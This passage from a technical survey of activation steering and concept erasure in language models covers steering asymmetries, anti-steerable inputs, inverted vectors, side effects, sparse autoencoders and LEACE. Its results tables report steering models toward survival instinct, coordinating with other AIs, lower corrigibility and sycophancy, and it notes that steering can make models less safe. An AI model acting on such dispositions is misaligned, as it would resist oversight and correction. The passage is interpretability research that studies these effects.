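This guarantee holds only for shifts that start from the other class, but an ordinary prompt can start anywhere. If the negative examples are at −1 and the positive ones at +1, the vector has length 2. Adding it to a prompt at 0.5 gives 2.5, far beyond the positive examples. The shift is the same size however much of the behaviour is already present, a limitation that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) also notes.

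The theorem also concerns distances at a single layer, and the layers after it are nonlinear. If $f(\alpha)$ is the measured amount of the behaviour at steering strength $\alpha$, then for modest strengths

$$f(\alpha) \approx f(0) + a\alpha + b\alpha^2.$$

Adding the vector at strength 1 changes the behaviour by $a + b$, and subtracting it changes the behaviour by $-a + b$, where $a$ is the linear term and $b$ is the squared term. These changes are equal and opposite only if $b$ is zero. If $b$ is larger than $a$ in absolute value, both move the behaviour the same way, much as steering in either direction along a random vector tends to raise the same tokens. Stronger steering makes this more likely because the squared term grows faster than the linear one. It can also take activations outside the range that later layers normally receive.

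The negative examples may show the absence of a behaviour instead of its opposite, as with a truth direction that is either present or absent. Talking like a pirate has no opposite in the way that refusing a request has complying, so there is no reason to expect a recognisable opposite style when a pirate vector is subtracted on an ordinary prompt.

### The first two-way results

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) popularised the difference in means as a steering vector in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. They recorded the activations at the two answer letters, averaged the differences between them, and added or subtracted the result at every token after the prompt. In open-ended answers, GPT-4 rated all seven behaviours as more present after addition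 and less present after subtraction.

The table shows the size of the two effects in their multiple-choice results for Llama 2 13B Chat. Each value is the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, averaged over 50 test questions.

| Behaviour | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | Change from subtracting | Change from adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
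| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | −0.12 | +0.26 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −0.12 | +0.24 |
| Myopia (preferring immediate reward) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | −0.07 | +0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | −0.22 | +0.08 |

Adding the vector had at least twice the effect of subtracting it for the first five behaviours, but subtracting had the larger effect for refusal. Sycophancy fell whether the vector was added or subtracted, which corresponds to $a = 0.02$ and $b = -0.05$ in the formula above. Fifty questions is a small sample, but sycophancy also fell whether a system prompt encouraged or discouraged it.

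Part of the asymmetry comes from the model's starting probability, since a probability of 0.78 has little room to rise. With a system prompt that encouraged myopia, the unsteered probability was 0.81 instead of 0.49. Subtracting the vector then lowered it by 0.33 and adding it raised it by only 0.13, so subtracting now had the larger effect, where adding had before.

Im and Li tested seven similar behaviours on the 7-billion-parameter chat model, choosing the best strength separately for each direction. The average probability of the matching answer was 62–88% after adding the vector and 14–32% after subtracting it. Steering gave good control in both directions, but we can't tell whether the effects were equal without the unsteered probabilities.

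Im and Li also separately examined questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the matching answer. Adding the difference-in-means vector lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. A vector from a trained classifier raised it by 1 to 12 points, although for most behaviours it did much worse than the difference in means over all the questions. This fits the overshooting explanation, because the classifier's vector was shorter. Im and Li offer the related explanation that the difference in means is the best way to move negative examples to the positive side, but is not designed to account for examples that are already there.

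### Inputs that respond the wrong way

An average can also hide inputs on which a vector works backwards. Tan, Chanin and colleagues looked for such inputs in 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and subtracted the other answer's score from the score of the answer matching the behaviour. They fitted a line to these differences against steering strength. A negative slope means adding the vector tends to make the behaviour less likely, and they call such inputs anti-steerable.

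In several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 36 datasets with the Llama model, mostly with the vector added at strength 1. The vector had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all inputs, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%. The average effect was still in the intended direction for each of the seven kinds of prompt used to build the vectors.

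These results concern a reversed sign. The slope combines the effects of adding and subtracting the vector, so it can't show whether the two effects are equal. The steering score that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used for truth has the same limitation.

One cause of anti-steerable inputs is the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised which answer was "A" or "B" and which was "Yes" or "No", so that the vector wouldn't just encode a letter or word. The vectors still worked better when the matching answer was one particular option, and that option differed between datasets. This could happen if adding the vector also makes "Yes" more likely on every question. Suppose it raises the matching answer's score by 0.5 because of the behaviour, and raises "Yes" over "No" by 1. The total effect is +1.5 when the matching answer is "Yes" and −0.5 when it is "No", so half the inputs are anti-steerable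 even though the average effect is +0.5. Some of the datasets had two clusters of inputs, one of them with negative slopes, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

Braun and colleagues found that the geometry of the training data predicts which datasets have this problem. A vector was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and also when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer treatment of the same model and datasets, Braun (2026) concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

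Even a well-aligned vector may fail on particular inputs. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the ideal shift for an input as the change from its current activation to one that expresses the concept. A vector averaged over many inputs has a part along that shift and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can help or hinder steering, depending on which other concepts it contains. On their account, one can estimate the size of this part but can't tell from difference vectors alone whether it will help or hinder, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. Suppressing the concept has a different endpoint and therefore a different ideal shift, so success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other.

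### Vectors that detect a behaviour but suppress it

Anti-steerable inputs are exceptions to a vector's average effect, but sometimes the average itself has the wrong sign. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* calls these cases inverted-steering vectors. Each vector is the difference in means of one attention head's output, and it must meet three conditions to count as inverted:

- It separates positive examples from negative ones well, with the positive examples scoring higher.
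- The behaviour decreases fairly steadily as the steering strength goes from negative to positive.
- The effect is large. The measure is the highest average score when subtracting the vector minus the lowest average score when adding it.

The researchers found such vectors in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for all five concepts they tested: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. One wealth-seeking vector in Qwen separated the examples with an AUROC of 0.97, but the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell with each increase in steering strength. The total effect was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

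In Gemma, 529 head-concept pairs passed the threshold for detection. Of these, 85 had a steady inverted effect of at least 0.1 and 95 had a steady effect in the expected direction. Detection alone would therefore have given the wrong steering sign for almost half of the pairs with a clear effect. The problem was much smaller for whole-layer outputs, where most steering takes place. By the same standard, only 4 of 91 pairs were inverted and 13 had the expected direction. None of the 4 inverted pairs had an effect of 0.3 or more.

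A head could behave this way if it responds to a behaviour by counteracting it. Its output would be a good sign of the behaviour, and increasing that output would strengthen the counteraction. Ahmad and colleagues found something similar for truth, where many later components worked against the main neurons. The study of inverted vectors finds a trace of the inversion in later heads, but doesn't establish that counteraction causes it.

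To measure this trace, the researchers steer one head and run the model on questions without generating answers. For each later head that detects the concept well, let $a'$ be its normal output, $a'_\alpha$ its output under steering at strength $\alpha$, and $\mu'$ its own difference in means. They compute

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\text{mean of } \mu' \cdot (a'_\alpha - a')}{\text{standard deviation of } \mu' \cdot a'},$$

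fit a line to $\kappa_\alpha$ over several strengths, and average the slopes over the later heads. A negative average means that adding the vector makes later heads respond as if the concept were less present, so its sign should be reversed.

The sign of this score correctly classified 82% of 90 vectors, half of them inverted, and its AUROC was 0.91. The researchers had picked these vectors for their strong effects, so heads with weaker effects may be harder to classify. Computing the score also takes much less compute than generating and grading text. For corrigibility in Gemma, the researchers estimate that scoring 128 heads takes 2.6 GPU-hours, compared with 127 GPU-hours for generation alone.

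They then used the score to improve inference-time intervention, which steers the attention heads that best detect a concept, all with the same sign. They reversed the sign for heads with negative scores and tested promoting and suppressing the five concepts in the three models. This change improved 27 of the 30 results, by 0.9% to 138%. The largest gain was for corrigibility in Gemma, and all three exceptions were in Qwen.

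Correcting signs doesn't guarantee control in both directions. In tests of truthfulness in Qwen, the unsteered model scored 0.83. When used to promote truthfulness, the original method raised the score to 0.91 and the corrected method to only 0.86. When used to suppress truthfulness, they scored 0.85 and 0.83 respectively, so neither method made the model less truthful.

### Predicting the effect of a vector

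Braun and colleagues found that the separation between classes predicted well whether a vector would work. But Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relation between separation and success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (correlation −0.045).

Braun and colleagues divided the distance between the class means by the spread of the activations, while Bas and Novak used a raw difference, which can be large simply because activations vary a lot. Bas and Novak also describe this difference inconsistently, in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. They measured success by how strongly the steered answers showed a trait, without subtracting how strongly unsteered answers showed it. A trait that the model already displays would therefore score well even if steering did nothing. Their result is a good reason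 not to rely on raw distance, but it doesn't refute the finding about overlap.

Bas and Novak's behaviours included pirates and public figures such as Marie Curie, which have no obvious opposite. Their negative prompts asked for "opposite or neutral behavior", which mixes two kinds of negative class. They tested only positive strengths, from 1 to 20, and trait expression typically rose and then fell as the vector got stronger. Past the peak, the sign of the vector therefore no longer determines the direction of the change.

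A vector can also change behaviours other than its target. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) measured these side effects among 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Steering for one behaviour had a significant effect on the other in 33–50% of the pairs tested. When two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. For instance, steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

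Such results don't require any nonlinearity. Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the directions used to read them are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Adding the thoroughness vector raises the uncertainty reading by 0.5, and adding the uncertainty vector lowers the thoroughness reading by 0.5. Subtracting either vector would exactly reverse its effects. The asymmetry arises because the direction used to change a behaviour differs from the direction used to read it.

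The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't capture this asymmetry. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five variants explained 23%. Ong and colleagues did better with a linear map from the steered layer to a later one, learned from ordinary text, followed by a probe for each behaviour. Among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be strongest, this method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The measured responses were close to linear within the range of strengths that left the text intact, so curvature may matter less at moderate strengths than the results for very strong steering suggest.

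Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, report that steering vectors for traits unrelated to safety can make a model safer or less safe, and that reversing a vector's sign roughly reverses the shift. Ong and colleagues found that a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal in their models, so a low similarity is not enough to show that a vector is harmless.

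### Why sparse autoencoders misdescribe steering vectors

Researchers might be able to anticipate a steering vector's side effects if an SAE could list the concepts in it. A steering vector has as many entries as an activation, so an SAE's encoder can take it as input. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why the resulting list is misleading in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their main example is a corrigibility vector in Gemma 2 2B, which they decomposed with a Gemma Scope SAE.

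The first problem is that the SAE learned to encode whole activations, not differences between them. A steering vector is much shorter than a typical activation, so the encoder's offset $b_e$ outweighs the vector's own contribution $W^\top v$. Mayne and colleagues showed this by encoding both the steering vector and a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active latents were the same, with similar values.

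| Latent | Steering vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve this. Ordinary activations contain a component that is present regardless of the text. On latent 4888, for example, this component has a large negative projection, which the encoder's large positive offset cancels. Both members of a training pair contain the component, so subtracting one from the other removes it, and scaling the difference can't restore it.

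The second problem is that a standard SAE can't give latents negative coefficients. Describing a steering vector requires them, because the vector subtracts whatever is stronger in the negative examples. Of the latents active on positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones, so the SAE's description of the vector leaves out their contribution. This percentage counts every latent equally, so it doesn't measure how much of the vector's effect is missing.

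An SAE can also represent a negative coefficient on one latent as a positive activation of another. Latent 14004 was strongly active on negative prompts but not on positive ones, so the steering vector projects negatively on its direction. The SAE set latent 14004 to zero and activated latent 3517 instead. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of latent 14004. A vector consisting only of −4 times latent 14004's direction would therefore have a projection of about +3.3 on latent 3517's. Someone reading the SAE's output would conclude that steering adds one concept, when it mainly removes another.

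Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two members of each pair separately and then subtracting:

$$c = \text{average of } \big(z(h_+) - z(h_-)\big).$$

Both inputs are then ordinary activations, and $c$ can have negative entries even though the latents themselves can't be negative. The decoder is linear apart from its fixed bias, which cancels in the subtraction, so $Dc$ equals the average difference between the two reconstructions. It differs from the steering vector only by the average difference between the SAE's errors on the positive and negative examples. Mayne and colleagues proposed this method but didn't test it.

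They didn't test signed dictionaries as a remedy either. An SAE with signed latents could represent negative coefficients directly, but it would not solve the first problem, because its encoder would still have learned its offsets from whole activations. Encoding the pairs separately addresses both problems without signed latents. With this method, an ordinary SAE that has separate latents for "true" and "false" would give a truth vector a positive coefficient on one and a negative coefficient on the other.

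## How can one category be erased or swapped for another?

Subtracting a steering vector, removing a variable and replacing one category with another are different edits that give the same result only for some inputs. Researchers often use subtraction when they want to do one of the other two.

### Three edits on one example

Suppose a model's average representation is $\mu_T = (8, 1)$ for true statements and $\mu_F = (4, 1)$ for false ones, and its representation of a statement about an invented city is $(6, 3)$. The first coordinate encodes truth, so the truth direction is $u = (1, 0)$. The difference in means is $\delta = \mu_T - \mu_F = (4, 0)$.

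Adding the opposite value moves every activation by the same amount:

$$h' = h - \delta.$$

Removing the variable gives every activation the same projection $c$ on the truth direction:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - c)\,u.$$

Replacing "true" with "false" moves the true statements and leaves everything else alone:

$$h' = h + \mu_F - \mu_T \ \text{ if } h \text{ is true}, \qquad h' = h \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

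| Edit | True (8, 1) | False (4, 1) | Invented city (6, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the opposite value | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Remove, with $c = 0$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Remove, with $c = 6$ | (6, 1) | (6, 1) | (6, 3) |
| Replace true with false | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (6, 3) |
| Reflect around 6 | (4, 1) | (8, 1) | (6, 3) |

The edit in the last row doubles the correction in the removal formula, which swaps the two values. Every edit except removal turns an average true statement into an average false one, so those edits can't be distinguished by testing only on true statements.

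The difference in means, $\delta$, is a good direction for the first edit. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proves in a blog post that every linear predictor of a binary concept that beats a constant guess has a positive dot product with $\delta$. Subtracting $\delta$ therefore lowers the score of all such predictors, and no other direction is guaranteed to do this. The proof establishes only the sign of the change, not where the activation ends up.

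### Zero is rarely the neutral value

Removal often means setting the projection to zero. In the example, this makes true and false statements identical along the truth direction, so no new probe could use that direction to separate them. But zero is 4 below the average false statement. If a later layer treats any projection under 6 as "false", it will treat every statement as false. Setting the projection to 6, midway between the class averages, favours neither class. Zero would be neutral only if it were the midpoint, as with averages of +2 and −2.

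*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* argues that steering in general has no reason to treat the zero vector as a default, because typical activations are far from the origin and the usual level of most behaviours isn't "none". Its method measures each projection from a reference point taken from real examples and sets it to a chosen level. In one recurrent language model, zeroing a projection produced nonsense, while the method with a reference point produced coherent text.

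The midpoint is also neutral only in some senses. Setting every projection to the overall mean changes activations less, in mean squared distance, than setting it to any other constant. If false statements project to 4, true ones to 8, and three quarters of the statements are true, that mean is 7, which a later layer with a threshold at 6 would classify as "true". If truth is instead a direction that is either present or absent, removing it means setting the projection to 4, the value for false statements.

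### When is a category linearly erased?

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that if all the categories in a set have the same mean activation, and only then, no linear probe can predict the category with a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as that of logistic regression.

If all the categories have the same mean, a linear probe with a convex loss can do no better than one that gives every input the same score. This is because the probe's average score on a category equals its score at the category's mean, and giving every member of the category that average score can't increase the loss. If two means differ, a logistic probe can do better than that by putting some weight along the difference.

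Making the means of $K$ categories equal requires removing at most $K - 1$ dimensions. Measured from the overall mean and weighted by how common each category is, the category means sum to zero, so they span at most $K - 1$ dimensions. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An earlier method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it uses, removed 360, and a new classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

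Many edits make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the affine one that changes the activations least:

$$h' = h - W^{+}PW(h - \mu).$$

It subtracts the overall mean $\mu$ from the activation, whitens the result with $W$, and uses $P$ to project it onto the span of the whitened category means. It then undoes the whitening with $W^{+}$ and subtracts the result from the original activation.

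The whitening matters when the variable shares a direction with other variables. Let $x = \pm1$ be a statement's topic and $z = \pm1$ its truth value, independent of each other, and let the activation be $(x, x + z)$. The mean difference between true and false statements lies along the second coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero gives $(x, 0)$, an average squared change of 2. LEACE uses the first coordinate to keep the topic in the second, which gives $(x, x)$, an average squared change of 1.

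### Removing one category leaves the rest

Suppose user, assistant and tool text are equally common and lie at (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), the corners of a triangle. The one-vs-rest direction for "user" is the horizontal axis. Setting the horizontal coordinate to zero moves the three points to (0, 0), (0, 1.73) and (0, −1.73).

Assistant and tool text are as far apart as before. The user text now has the same mean as the other two combined, so a linear probe for "user or not" does no better than a constant guess. A three-way softmax probe can still identify all three roles every time if it scores "assistant" as $y$, "tool" as $-y$ and "user" as a constant 1, where $y$ is the second coordinate. Erasing the role variable therefore requires removing both dimensions. In a second post, EleutherAI shows that the covariances LEACE uses are multiples of the $K$ one-vs-rest mean differences,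 so removing the span of those differences is enough.

### Erasure in working models

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, after which linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier trained before the edit fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations.

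They also erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones, since editing one layer changes the activations in the next. The table shows prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is a similar method that has no mean term and doesn't correct for correlated features.

| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Guessing from token frequencies |
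|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The random control shows that the models rely on the erased dimensions in particular, but the loss overstates how much they depend on part-of-speech information. In three of the four Pythia models, including the largest, LEACE made predictions worse than guessing from token frequencies alone. Losing grammatical information can't explain this, so the edit must also have disturbed other things. SAL did more damage in every case. This may be because it lacks a mean term and so moves activations to the wrong neutral point, or because it doesn't correct for correlations.

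Erasing a direction may also remove little of what distinguishes two inputs. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation from BERT and measured the distance between the activations of closely matched sentences. The distance shrank by 3% at layer 6 and 10% at layer 11, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. The edits passed 8 of 11 checks of whether they affected only the intended concept.

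### Swapping requires the current category

Erasing a category and replacing it can have quite different effects on behaviour. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, point out that a model with no internal distinction between toxic and harmless text might produce more toxic text, since it could no longer avoid it. Someone who wants harmless text needs to move the toxic activations and leave the harmless ones where they are. The researchers prove that the smallest affine edit of this kind that makes the two means equal is a shift:

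$$h' = h + \mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}.$$

The formula applies only to inputs in the source category, so we have to know which inputs those are. In the triangle of roles, the shift from user to tool is (−3, −1.73). Adding it to assistant text at (−1, 1.73) gives (−4, 0), which is outside the triangle and equally far from "assistant" and "tool".

One can avoid this by erasing all $K - 1$ dimensions and then adding $\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu$, which sends every category's mean to the target's mean. But this also moves inputs to which no category applies into the target category. In the truth example, every projection is set to 4, so the statement about the invented city is represented as false too.

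Language is a convenient test because the source language is usually known from the prompt. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) computed each language's mean activation over translations of the same sentences. When a prompt in one language asked for an answer in another, they subtracted the source language's mean from the target language's mean and added a scaled version of the difference at every layer. The table shows averages over eight languages. An answer counts as correct only if it is also in the requested language.

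| Model | Lines in the requested language, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1% → 93.7% | 16.6% → 25.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.0% → 88.1% | 27.8% → 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% → 76.1% | 17.9% → 27.4% |

The swap works well for changing the language of Llama's answers, but it raises accuracy much less. Dividing the second column by the first suggests that about half of the answers in the requested language were correct before steering and about a quarter afterwards. Either steering makes answers worse, or before steering Llama mostly kept to the requested language on questions it could answer.

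Other tests of side effects gave mixed results. On translated multiple-choice exams, steering changed Llama's accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, though the model only had to name an option. Llama's accuracy on open questions fell from 64.4% to 61.3% when the prompt and answer were in the same language and the researchers added only the target vector.

The source category can also vary within a text. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a language vector only to tokens where SAE latents for the source language are active, because adding it everywhere made the model worse at predicting text in other languages. Such an edit will miss tokens where those latents fail to fire, for instance because of absorption.

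*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) instead trains one nonlinear classifier for all the categories and edits each activation by following the classifier's gradient. The edit therefore depends on the starting activation, as in the gradient-based edits to Othello boards.

### One-way swaps without a detector

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, look for a single affine map that moves the source category to the target with as little other change as possible. For two equally common categories, their solution amounts to

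$$h' = h + s(h)\,(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{source}}),$$

where $s(h)$ is a linear score that averages 1 on the source category. The score replaces the yes-or-no detector. If it is close to zero on the target category, the edit leaves target inputs alone.

They compared this with two forms of reflection for turning horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator. The plain version reflects around zero, and the LEACE version uses the overall mean and whitening. The first two columns show how well the images matched the word "motorcycle". The last column shows how far images of cows moved from the originals, so lower is better.

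| Method | Horse prompts | Motorcycle prompts | Change in cow images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| Plain reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 |
| LEACE reflection | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles, but both reflections also turned motorcycles into horses. The smaller change in cows came almost entirely from the mean and the whitening.

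MidSteer has an advantage only when some inputs fall outside the two categories. If every input is either true or false, and the two are equally common, a score that averages 1 on true statements must average −1 on false ones. The edit then moves false statements to "true", so it too is a reflection.

An attempt to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat is less convincing as a swap. At the highest strength, toxicity fell from 0.371 to 0.281, but the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, so the result looks more like partial removal. Scores on unrelated concepts barely changed (8.46 to 8.48), whereas plain reflection at the same strength lowered them to 3.11 without reducing toxicity.

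### What linear erasure leaves behind

Information about a category can remain after the category means are made equal. An example is the model that stores truth with strength 2 and whether two names match with strength 3. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the true and false means differ only in the truth coordinate, so LEACE removes only that coordinate and leaves the match coordinate intact.

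| Statement | Before (truth, match) | After |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Affirmative, false | (−2, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Negated, true | (2, −3) | (0, −3) |
| Negated, false | (−2, 3) | (0, 3) |

A linear probe trained on the whole dataset now learns nothing about truth. One trained only on affirmative statements still separates true from false perfectly, as does one trained only on negated statements, but with the sign reversed. If the model also stores polarity, a nonlinear probe can combine it with this signed difference to recover truth for all statements. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes equal means over a whole dataset from equal means within each class of the task. Differences within professions may also explain why the gender gap returned when Belrose and colleagues retrained their classifier.

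*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also notes that a linear score can still rank inputs by class better than chance after erasure. Suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores +1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.75. If the classes are equally common, a threshold at 0.5 is right 87.5% of the time, although logistic regression would give the score zero weight.

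Later layers can use such traces to rebuild the variable. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a measure of an object's spatial extent after a transformer's first block. The share of its variance that a linear probe could explain fell from 0.903 to about zero, but returned to 0.909 after the next block's attention step, compared with 0.912 without the edit. The variable was continuous and the model wasn't a language model, but the result shows why erasing a variable at one layer may not stop a model from using it.

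Knowing each input's category allows a smaller edit, but because the edit then depends on the label, it can leave new clues that make the nonlinear traces worse. For two equally common classes, EleutherAI's version moves each class half of $\delta$ towards the other, so averages of 8 and 4 both become 6. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than those trained on the original data. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reported similar backfiring with every quadratic erasure method it tested, but found LEACE reliable.

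In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder to remove nonlinear traces of the category as well. The encoder is trained to produce a code that is statistically independent of the category, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code and a category label. The code is the erased version, and decoding it with a different label swaps the category without knowing the original one. They prove that erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect, the code is fully independent of the category, and everything else in the activation is also independent of the category. Training doesn't guarantee these conditions.
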